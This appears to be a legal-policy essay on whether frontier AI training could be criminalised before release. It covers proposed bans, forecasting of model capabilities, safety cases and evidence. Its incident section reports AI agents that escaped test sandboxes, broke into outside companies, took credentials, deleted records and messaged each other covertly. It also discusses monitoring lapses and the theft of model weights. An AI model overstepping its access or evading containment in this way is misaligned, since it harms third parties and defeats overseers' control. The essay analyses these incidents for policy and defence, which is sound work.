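The broadest proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their bill, proposes that no person or entity may "develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves them.

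An AI system would count as superintelligent if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It would also count if it could make and carry out a plan to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The first part of the definition is easy to meet, because a system would only have to match human performance. The summary does not say whether this means an average person or an expert, or how broad the range must be. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models already qualify because they outscore most people in exams on dozens of subjects. A defence lawyer could reply that the same models make mistakes at work that no competent employee would make. The second part is closer to what most people fear, but nobody could safely test whether a model met it.

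The words "can easily be modified" add to the uncertainty, because a developer would have to know what strangers might do with its model after training it further, and what counts as easy. The words are meant, sensibly, to stop a company from training an extremely capable model and then adding only superficial restrictions.

The summary doesn't specify a mental element, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. When a federal statute doesn't specify one, American courts usually read some knowledge requirement into a serious crime. The prosecutor would probably have to prove that executives knew their system had the features that made it superintelligent. That is much easier after testing the finished model than on the first day of its training.

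However, the bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. A company that started a forbidden training run during the pause would break the law immediately, whatever the model could do. The summary does not define advanced development. If the bill defines it by the amount of computing power used, then of the four measures, this one would most clearly make the crime begin when training starts. A company could then be guilty even if its model turned out to be harmless, and 20 years is a very long sentence for that.

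The penalties would cover anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban. This could extend the ban on superintelligence to the start of training as well, because some companies have said publicly that they want to build superintelligence. Such statements are evidence of intent, and a large training run could be the substantial step that the law of attempt requires. A cautious company could stop using the word "superintelligence", and the prosecutor would then need internal documents to show that its aim had not changed.

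Sanders and Casar describe the bill's 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. This is accurate only for the fairly narrow crime in 18 U.S.C. § 832, which carries up to 20 years for helping the nuclear weapons programme of a terrorist organisation or a state that sponsors terrorism. Developing an atomic weapon carries a minimum of 25 years, while building a civilian reactor without a licence usually carries a maximum of 10. The proposed penalty falls between the two, which is odd for a technology that the sponsors believe could disempower humanity.

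Press reports differ on whether Sanders has introduced the bill. On 3 September, the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that he had. Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, wrote that he planned to. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how much support the sponsors had and that they had not yet released the full text. The details of the offence, including its mental element, may therefore differ from the summary.

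### Why is a purpose easier to prove than a capability?

Suppose police arrive a few hours after two people start training AI models. One is fine-tuning an image model on abuse images, and the other is pretraining what may become the world's most capable model. Neither model can yet do anything the law forbids.

The first case is already strong because the police have the folder, the captions describing each picture for the model, and perhaps messages in which the accused promises the results to other people. A jury can see from this evidence what the accused was trying to make without understanding neural networks. The accused had that purpose before the training started, and the evidence for it will not change if the run fails.

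In the second case, the police can seize an equally detailed plan, but it will describe a lawful aim: a large general-purpose model that is good at mathematics, programming and science. The alleged danger is an ability that the finished model may or may not have. Even a full confession would not establish whether the model will have it, because the developer does not know either.

The same skill can also be useful or dangerous, since a model that finds flaws in software helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. A CSA image generator, like the smallpox virus, has almost no legitimate private use, so once the prosecutor has proved the purpose, there is no argument left about whether the benefits justified the risk. The developer of a capable general-purpose model could argue that they did, and might be right.

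But defendants can disguise their purpose. They might describe a generator as a tool for artists, just as McFadden labelled his bath salts "not for human consumption". Courts can check such labels against the training data, the advertising and the examples the seller shows to customers. This works less well for a developer who is merely indifferent. A company might train a model on every image it can collect, knowing that some are illegal, and not bother to remove them. Section 72 would probably not apply, because the company did not build the model for creating CSA images, although the result might be just as harmful.

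The Tennessee bill shows that an offence can rest on a provable purpose and still be unreasonable. It covered purposes that developers openly pursue and many users welcome. A prosecutor could easily have proved that a company had trained its chatbot to give emotional support, but would have found it harder to explain why this deserved 15 years in prison. A purpose-based offence is fair only if people broadly agree that the purpose is wrong.

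Few purposes in frontier AI meet that condition. A legislature could ban training a model for terrorism or for breaking into computers without permission. Criminal groups might do either, and the law would be right to stop them before the model was finished. But safety researchers train models to misbehave, and security companies train them to hack, so the offence would need a testing defence like the one in the British Act. It would also miss the companies that build the most capable models, because they aim to sell a general-purpose assistant and any danger from it would be a side effect.

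A legislature that wants to cover those companies during training therefore has to base the offence on something other than the developer's purpose. Sanders and Casar's pause would forbid the training run itself, while Kidron's clause on unassessed chatbots would have required a precaution. The pause would stop even careful developers, whom a required precaution would let continue, so Kidron's clause is the better model for a lasting criminal offence, provided that the legislature says what an adequate assessment contains and when the developer must complete it.

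## What harm have models done before release?

Models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, and Google made a similar disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Nobody died, and the known damage was mostly to data and computer security. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have published the fullest accounts, had an interest in how the incidents looked, but they also admitted much that a prosecutor would want to know.

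### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 10 July, during an internal evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards. Containment failed, and agents reached the internet and searched other companies' computers for the answers.

A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* called it "newly released" when OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

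The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and obtained some private data. According to a statement reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and OpenAI (2026) found that they had used four accounts on other services. The break-in did not improve their scores, because most of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's scoring procedure would have accepted.

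The first signs of trouble had appeared in training. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents, although they were supposed to work separately, and on 26 May one reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed such behaviour in late May. In early July agents caused an outage, and OpenAI's security staff repaired the affected system and let the evaluations resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know that agents had been exchanging messages. OpenAI was not running its monitoring software on these evaluations. The version in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

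OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and later locked away the research model's weights. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that the largest planned runs were still on hold.

METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request. But the company asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The weeks before that would matter more in a criminal case, because they show what the company knew when it let the evaluations continue.

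### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations, beginning in April. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

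- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

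Anthropic (2026) later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. It also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records as well as copying them. All four incidents happened in evaluations that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the search. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The same post mentions an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Institute staff had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

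### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI's next publicised failure happened during training and did no known damage. A research model that was not supposed to have access to the live internet sent questions to a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reported that monitoring software detected this after about 15 minutes and that a human reviewer began examining it three minutes later. But staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run, partly because they were unsure whether they should, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

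OpenAI abandoned that model and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. No regulator had ordered either of OpenAI's pauses. They were expensive, but they show that a developer can stop a large programme of training at short notice, so it could comply with a law that required it to stop.

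By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One was the Australian government. Mediafax reported that an agent had entered a health-services portal on 18 June and opened some private files, though no individual's personal data. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the government a month later.

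### Which trigger would have reached each incident?

| Incident | Start trigger | Completion trigger | Release trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | Yes, if the duties continue during testing | No, if the checkpoint came from an unfinished run | No |
| Anthropic, from April | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if training had ended | No |
| OpenAI, July | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if training had ended | At most for GPT-5.6 Sol |
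| OpenAI, 20 September | Yes | No, because the model was never finished | No |

A start trigger does best, but the table makes it look better than it is. The table shows only that the offence could have begun in time, and a prosecutor would still have had to prove that the developer broke a rule. OpenAI says it had tested its sandbox before the July evaluation, so it might well have complied with a law that required only a tested sandbox. It would have been in a much worse position under a law that required it to monitor every test of hacking ability.

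The faults in Anthropic's cases were in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, so there may have been nothing wrong when training began. An offence of training or testing a model without containment would have covered these cases, but an offence of *starting* to train without safeguards might not have.

A release trigger fails because it doesn't cover testing, where testers deliberately remove the safeguards that customers' models have. After the July incident, OpenAI compared the two arrangements and found that the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says its own public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in the three incidents it first reported. For this kind of harm, the model is more dangerous in the laboratory than on the market. GPT-5.6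 Sol was released publicly, but that would not help a prosecutor much, because the copies that joined the attack were running in an internal test.

Outside testers complicate the definition of release. If release means making a model available to anyone outside the company, lending Mythos 5 to the AI Security Institute was a release. A statute with that definition would discourage independent testing, so legislators would probably exempt approved testers. But a release offence with that exemption would not cover the institute's incident, and legislators would need a separate containment rule for it.

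### Can computer-crime law reach the company?

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. Law firms cited in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) say no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program carries out an intrusion that no human directed. An appeals court ruled on 5 August that Amazon was unlikely to win a CFAA claim over AI agents from the AI company Perplexity. But those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling gives little guidance on an agent that leaves its sandbox.

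Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Act, and how the break-in differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that got out of control. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. The courts upheld his conviction because he meant the program to enter computers without permission, even though he did not mean to do so much damage. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, meant their agents to attack software inside a sealed test.

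The difference is like that between shooting at a stranger and hitting a passer-by while shooting at a paper target. The second is not murder. It may be manslaughter if the shooter was grossly careless, but the CFAA has no equivalent of manslaughter.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) are more optimistic about a prosecution. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a note for clients of the law firm Ballard Spahr, they argue that section 1030(a)(5)(B) already contains a recklessness standard, which could apply to a company that deliberately disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. But under that provision recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access itself must still be intentional, which remains the main obstacle.

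There is evidence of carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were escaping their test environments. It is less clear that this was recklessness in the legal sense, because the team that saw the behaviour in May may not have included anyone who approved the later tests. American courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew, but they are reluctant to find a guilty intention in that way.

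The Los Angeles Times reported that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. That priority would exclude every incident described above.

English law has a similar gap. In its commentary *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990 and asks whether it should be a crime to "negligently or recklessly release" a system that can cause real cyber harm. Such an offence would cover the intrusion only if "release" were defined broadly, because OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage.

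State governments have turned instead to civil law, where neither California nor Florida has to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that developers must prevent cyberattacks "during model testing and development" as well as after launch, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California then sued OpenAI, accusing it of knowingly testing risky models in an insecure environment and misleading the public about its precautions, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on NBC News coverage. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless outsiders oversee it, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*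 reported.

### Would security rules be a better answer?

Many people in the industry would say these were testing accidents and the remedy is better testing. Anthropic at first described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers want). IANS took a similar view of OpenAI's report in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), and its advisers wanted clearer industry standards and controls.

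Anthropic now asks outside testers to take precautions that are mostly ordinary security measures. It asks them to run hacking tests without internet access by default, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to tell the model which targets it may attack, monitor it continuously, and check that the task can be solved. Checking that tasks could be solved might have helped OpenAI, whose models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93 per cent came from that group.

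Criminal liability might also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. A company that feared prosecution might have read fewer transcripts, or asked its lawyers before contacting anybody. But voluntary disclosure may already be incomplete. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public.

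Anthropic has since withdrawn part of its defence, concluding in a later assessment that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions until the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of a similar test, it did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Better sandboxes would contain this behaviour, but the models would still be prone to it.

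Voluntary improvements also have a mixed record. OpenAI tightened its security after July, but the upgrades had proved insufficient by September, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). However, the September incident was far less serious, and the monitoring software detected it quickly.

The case for security rules is persuasive about which conduct the law should address, and it gives a strong reason not to punish training as such, since many training runs and tests hurt nobody. But it does not settle how the law should treat a company that knowingly breaks a mandatory rule. After the July incident, OpenAI told staff to pause the relevant activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was a false alarm. If a similar rule had been law in September, and the alert had counted as severe, the company's own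 logs would have been proof of the breach. Prison would be absurd for a two-hour delay that harmed nobody, but less absurd for a manager who deliberately switched off the monitoring.

### Theft of a model's weights

A stolen model can do harm even if it passed every test. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals. Anthropic lists weight theft among the usual risks it guards against, and says that by spring 2026 its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

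An incident in April came close to this danger. Jungco (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's systems, days after its limited release (*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*). This was unauthorised use rather than theft of the weights, so Anthropic could in principle cut off the outsiders' access.

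Anyone who stole a model's weights would be committing a crime under existing law. It is less clear whether the developer should be guilty of failing to protect them. A checkpoint may be worth stealing long before training ends, so an offense that began when training was complete would begin too late, and one that began at release would never apply to a model the company kept for itself. SB 1047 would have required developers to secure a model before training began, which would have covered the whole period.

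No company can be sure of stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model's weights, so a fair offence would punish the company for knowingly failing to take specified precautions, not for the theft itself. The duty to take those precautions would also have to continue after the model is retired. OpenAI encrypted its July research model after deactivating it, but somebody could still steal the weights for as long as a copy exists.

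## What can be proved before the model exists?

A crime that begins on the first day of training could in principle have covered all the 2026 incidents. But a prosecutor would have to prove the offence from what existed on that day: the developer's plans, its equipment and the beliefs of its staff.

Much of the evidence about a training run is easy to obtain. Investigators can check the planned size of the run against the bills for the chips. They can read the list of datasets, which might include hacking exercises or papers on viruses. They can check whether anyone built a sandbox and, if so, inspect it. It is much harder to show what the finished model will be able to do, because the prosecutor needs a forecast, either the developer's own or an expert witness's.

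### What do scaling laws predict?

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Governor Newsom complained in his veto message that SB 1047 was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The best-established tool for such an analysis is the scaling law, a formula that relates the size of a training run to how well the resulting model predicts text.

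For each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A common form of the law is:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here C is the number of operations used in training. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate E, A and α from smaller runs. If α were 0.05, ten times as many operations would reduce the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, accepts that scaling laws make average loss predictable before training.

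A prosecutor would want to know what a given loss means in practice. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's figures for loss, which he calls log-perplexity, and urged other developers to do the same. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the probability that its models typically gave to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent.

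OpenAI reported that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below a loss of 0.8, even though that improvement looks modest. Pachocki stressed that this was not obvious in advance. He expects more new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A prosecutor could use his figures to prove that a planned model would predict text better than its predecessor, but not to prove what harm it could do.

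Loss also does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledged that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without reducing its loss. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If so, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI took the measurements. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having used little test data.

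### Can anyone forecast a particular ability?

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites Owen's study of BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks. Owen could predict a model's combined performance across the tasks from the scale of its training, but not its performance on individual tasks. A criminal case is likely to be about an individual task, such as breaking into a power company's network.

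Forecasting is difficult partly because many tasks have several stages. Suppose a model must get ten stages right to complete a cyberattack. If it succeeds at each stage 80 per cent of the time, it completes about 11 per cent of attacks. At 95 per cent it completes 60 per cent, and at 99 per cent it completes 90 per cent. Counting only completed attacks would show a sudden jump, even if testing each stage separately showed steady progress. The same paper cites research showing that apparent jumps often depend on the choice of measure in this way. Forecasters can therefore do better by testing the stages, but only if they know what the stages are.

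Researchers can check a forecasting method by pretending that an existing model has not yet been trained. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) did this for pass rates, meaning how often a model solves a test problem within a set number of attempts. The researchers fitted a formula to models trained with less computing power and used it to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most. The forecasts were useful if the fitted models included some trained with at least about a hundredth of that model's computing power. Without them, the errors grew and the formula became unreliable. Adding models trained with more computing power usually reduced the error until it levelled off.

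The study measured error in the logarithm of the pass rate, which can make a forecast of a rare success look more precise than it is. If the true pass rate is 10 per cent, a 10 per cent error on this scale means a forecast of 8 or 13 per cent. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the same error means a forecast of roughly 1 in 25,000 or 1 in 4,000, a difference that could matter a great deal for a weapon of mass destruction.

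Predicting when a model will acquire an ability that smaller models lack is harder still. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method from Snell and colleagues that uses small models to predict whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. OpenAI used to increase computing power about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, so this method would have covered only a small part of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Companies now release new versions every few months, and the method would be more useful if each is only slightly larger than the last.

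The survey also reports that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in different training runs, although some runs differ substantially. This helps a prosecutor who alleges that a company repeated a method that had already produced a dangerous model. Other research in the survey forecasts whether a model will memorise a particular passage, using either smaller finished models or partly trained checkpoints of the model itself. Because checkpoints exist only after training has begun, forecasts based on them could support a duty to stop a run, but not a charge of wrongly starting one.

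Models trained with similar computing power also vary considerably in reasoning and in following instructions, partly because of differences in data and later training, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). The paper therefore examines the performance a developer could attain with a given pretraining budget, rather than what an average developer would get. Legislators should focus on attainable performance too, because they need to know how dangerous a training run of a certain size could become before they decide which precautions to require.

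Some dangerous behaviours are too rare for ordinary tests to reveal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) discusses such behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis. If a small model gave this help once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests would have only about a 1 per cent chance of catching it. The developer could honestly report that it had seen no such behaviour and had no trend to extrapolate.

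A court could give some weight to a forecast when a developer repeats a familiar method on a slightly larger scale. It should give much less when the run is a hundred times larger than any before it or uses a new training method, which are probably the runs legislators worry about most.

### A better model from a smaller run

The amount of computing power the developer planned to use is the only thing a prosecutor can nearly always prove, but it is weak evidence of danger. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

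Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI concentrated on post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training much more valuable. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate, and the effect varies between tests.

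SB 1047's $100 million threshold could have covered the first of these runs but would have missed the second, although the two models would be about equally capable. A larger model can even be worse at the skill that matters. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

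It is also unclear what should count towards the total. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more computing power on GPT-5 overall once experiments are included. A developer might also use a large model to write training data for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the computing power used to train the large one. Legislators would have to settle this in a criminal statute, since a developer just below the threshold could otherwise go to prison over a disputed accounting rule.

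Computing thresholds still have a use despite these problems. Epoch AI expected later models to need more computing power again, and a large training run is still a reasonable sign that a developer is trying to build a frontier model. A threshold can determine who has to take precautions, but it cannot show that a particular model would have been dangerous.

### Safety cases before training

Industries that cannot prove in advance that a machine is safe often require the operator to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommended borrowing the idea from aviation and nuclear power, and discussed what still had to happen before safety cases could do much to inform decisions about AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan,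 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, which places it after training.

On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of OpenAI's agents got past its internet restrictions, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

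An inspector could check whether a developer follows many of the guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists attacking the sandbox with checkpoints from frontier runs to find its weaknesses, storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and monitoring agents live. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which work must stop. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. Those in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. An urgent alert that nobody acknowledges in time should pause the run automatically.

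In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi thought the full programme would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice but was not sure it would be enough. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. It also now considers training frontier models responsible only if it is done without live internet access.

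OpenAI's proposal is a better guide for a criminal statute because it does not cover pretraining. When reinforcement learning begins, a pretrained model already exists and the developer can test it. Reinforcement learning is also when the model starts taking actions that could harm outsiders. A law requiring a safety case at that point would still be a start trigger, since each reinforcement learning run is a training run, but prosecutors would have far more evidence than on the first day of pretraining. The main danger it would not cover is theft of the weights during pretraining.

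OpenAI has tried to gather evidence before a large training run. While its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold in August, it used smaller runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). By contrast, one part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches Critical, the most serious risk level. This rule applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, but someone must first find out that the model has reached that level.

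OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed thresholds that developers should not pass without showing that their safeguards are sufficient. Perplexity would be one of the main measures. It suits a crime that begins when training starts, because it is what scaling laws predict best. A prosecutor might be able to prove that executives expected a training run to cross a threshold, even if nobody knew which abilities the model would then have.

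But Pachocki had not set an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Developers measure loss on different texts, so a criminal threshold would need a common test that no company could choose for itself.

### Four things a jury could be asked to find

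A statute that applies from the start of training could make guilt depend on any of these findings:

- the future model would be dangerous;
- the developer consciously ran a substantial risk;
- required safeguards were missing;
- a required statement was false.

Suppose the law defines a danger threshold for AI models as the ability to attack a power grid without human help. It also requires a tested sandbox and continuous monitoring for large training runs. Before such a run, a company's researchers write a memo estimating a 20 per cent chance that the model will cross the threshold. The managers read the memo and start the run without either safeguard.

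If the 20 per cent estimate is accurate, four such runs in five will on average produce no dangerous model. A jury that had to be sure a particular model would be dangerous would therefore have to acquit all five developers, including the one whose model does cross the threshold, because nobody can tell on the first day of training which one that is. Legislators could make a 20 per cent chance enough to convict, but they would then be punishing people for taking a risk and should say so.

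The charge of consciously running a substantial risk is more promising. The memo is excellent evidence of what the managers knew, if the prosecutor can show that they read it. OpenAI's proposed reviews would help prove this, because each senior manager who approved a run would have seen the safety case.

But the memo does not settle whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. The 20 per cent is the chance of a dangerous model, not of a disaster. Suppose that one in 50 dangerous models trained without safeguards caused a disaster, and that the safeguards would have prevented nine in ten of those disasters. The chance of a disaster from this run would then be 0.4 per cent, of which leaving out the safeguards added 0.36 percentage points. A jury might well consider that added risk far too high when the disaster is an attack on a power grid. But both assumptions are invented, and an expert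 witness would have little experience from which to supply better figures. The defence could also dispute the 20 per cent by pointing to the poor record of long-range forecasts.

The missing safeguards are much easier to prove. Engineers can testify that nobody tested the sandbox, and logs will show whether the monitoring software was running. This evidence is the same in all five cases and does not depend on how the model turns out, so the jury does not need to understand scaling laws. If the offence requires knowledge, the prosecutor must also show that the managers knew the safeguards were missing, which their emails may reveal.

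A false statement about the present can be just as easy to prove. If the managers certified that they had tested the sandbox when they knew they had not, they lied. It is harder to prove that a statement about the future was false. Managers who told a regulator that the model would "probably" be harmless would have been telling the truth, according to their own researchers' figures. If they said they had no reason to expect a dangerous ability, the memo would contradict them, though they might claim they had sincerely disagreed with it.

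A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have forbidden large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they managed it, and would have set a civil penalty for doing so. "Misleading" could cover managers who mentioned the likely outcome but left out the 20 per cent chance. A criminal law would need to define the word carefully. It would also need to require developers to make a statement, since otherwise their safest course would be to say nothing.

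### Does this punish paperwork?

Four of the five developers in the example would stand trial over models that could never have attacked a power grid. They could reasonably complain that the state was prosecuting them for breaking an administrative rule.

The reply is that the managers ran an unjustified risk, whatever the outcome. Someone who fires a rifle into a stranger's house without checking whether anyone is home has behaved terribly even if the house is empty. A four-in-five chance that it was empty would not excuse the shooter. The managers likewise did not know which kind of model they were training, and they left out the precautions that would have mattered if it was dangerous.

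The strength of this reply depends on what was missing. A sandbox and live monitoring physically reduce the danger, so a developer who knowingly trains without them exposes other people to it. A company that has an excellent sandbox but files its safety case a week late exposes nobody to additional danger, and a modest fine would be enough. Another company might submit a well-written safety case for a sandbox that does not work. An offence based only on documents would convict the company that filed late and acquit the one with the faulty sandbox.

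The quality of a safety case raises the same problem, because OpenAI itself is still working out what a good one contains. A jury can decide whether a safety case existed, whether the right people approved it and whether the tests it describes took place, but it cannot easily decide whether the argument was good enough. This is another reason to have a regulator approve the plan beforehand, as in a drug trial.

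As with speed limits, the reply also works only if the rule covers conduct that is risky as a class. If a fifth of all runs above a threshold produced dangerous models, requiring a sandbox for every such run would be easy to justify. If the share were one in 10,000, a prison sentence for omitting the sandbox would look excessive. Forecasting research is more useful for writing such a rule than in an individual trial, because legislators can act on an approximate share for a whole class of runs, while a jury has to be sure about one defendant.

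### Would companies stop writing forecasts down?

Many companies would rather not have a memo that could help send its readers to prison. Lawyers might tell researchers to give their estimates in person, or managers might press them for an estimate of 2 per cent instead of 20. The public would then be worse off, because the developer would know less about its own model and have less reason to prepare for the worst.

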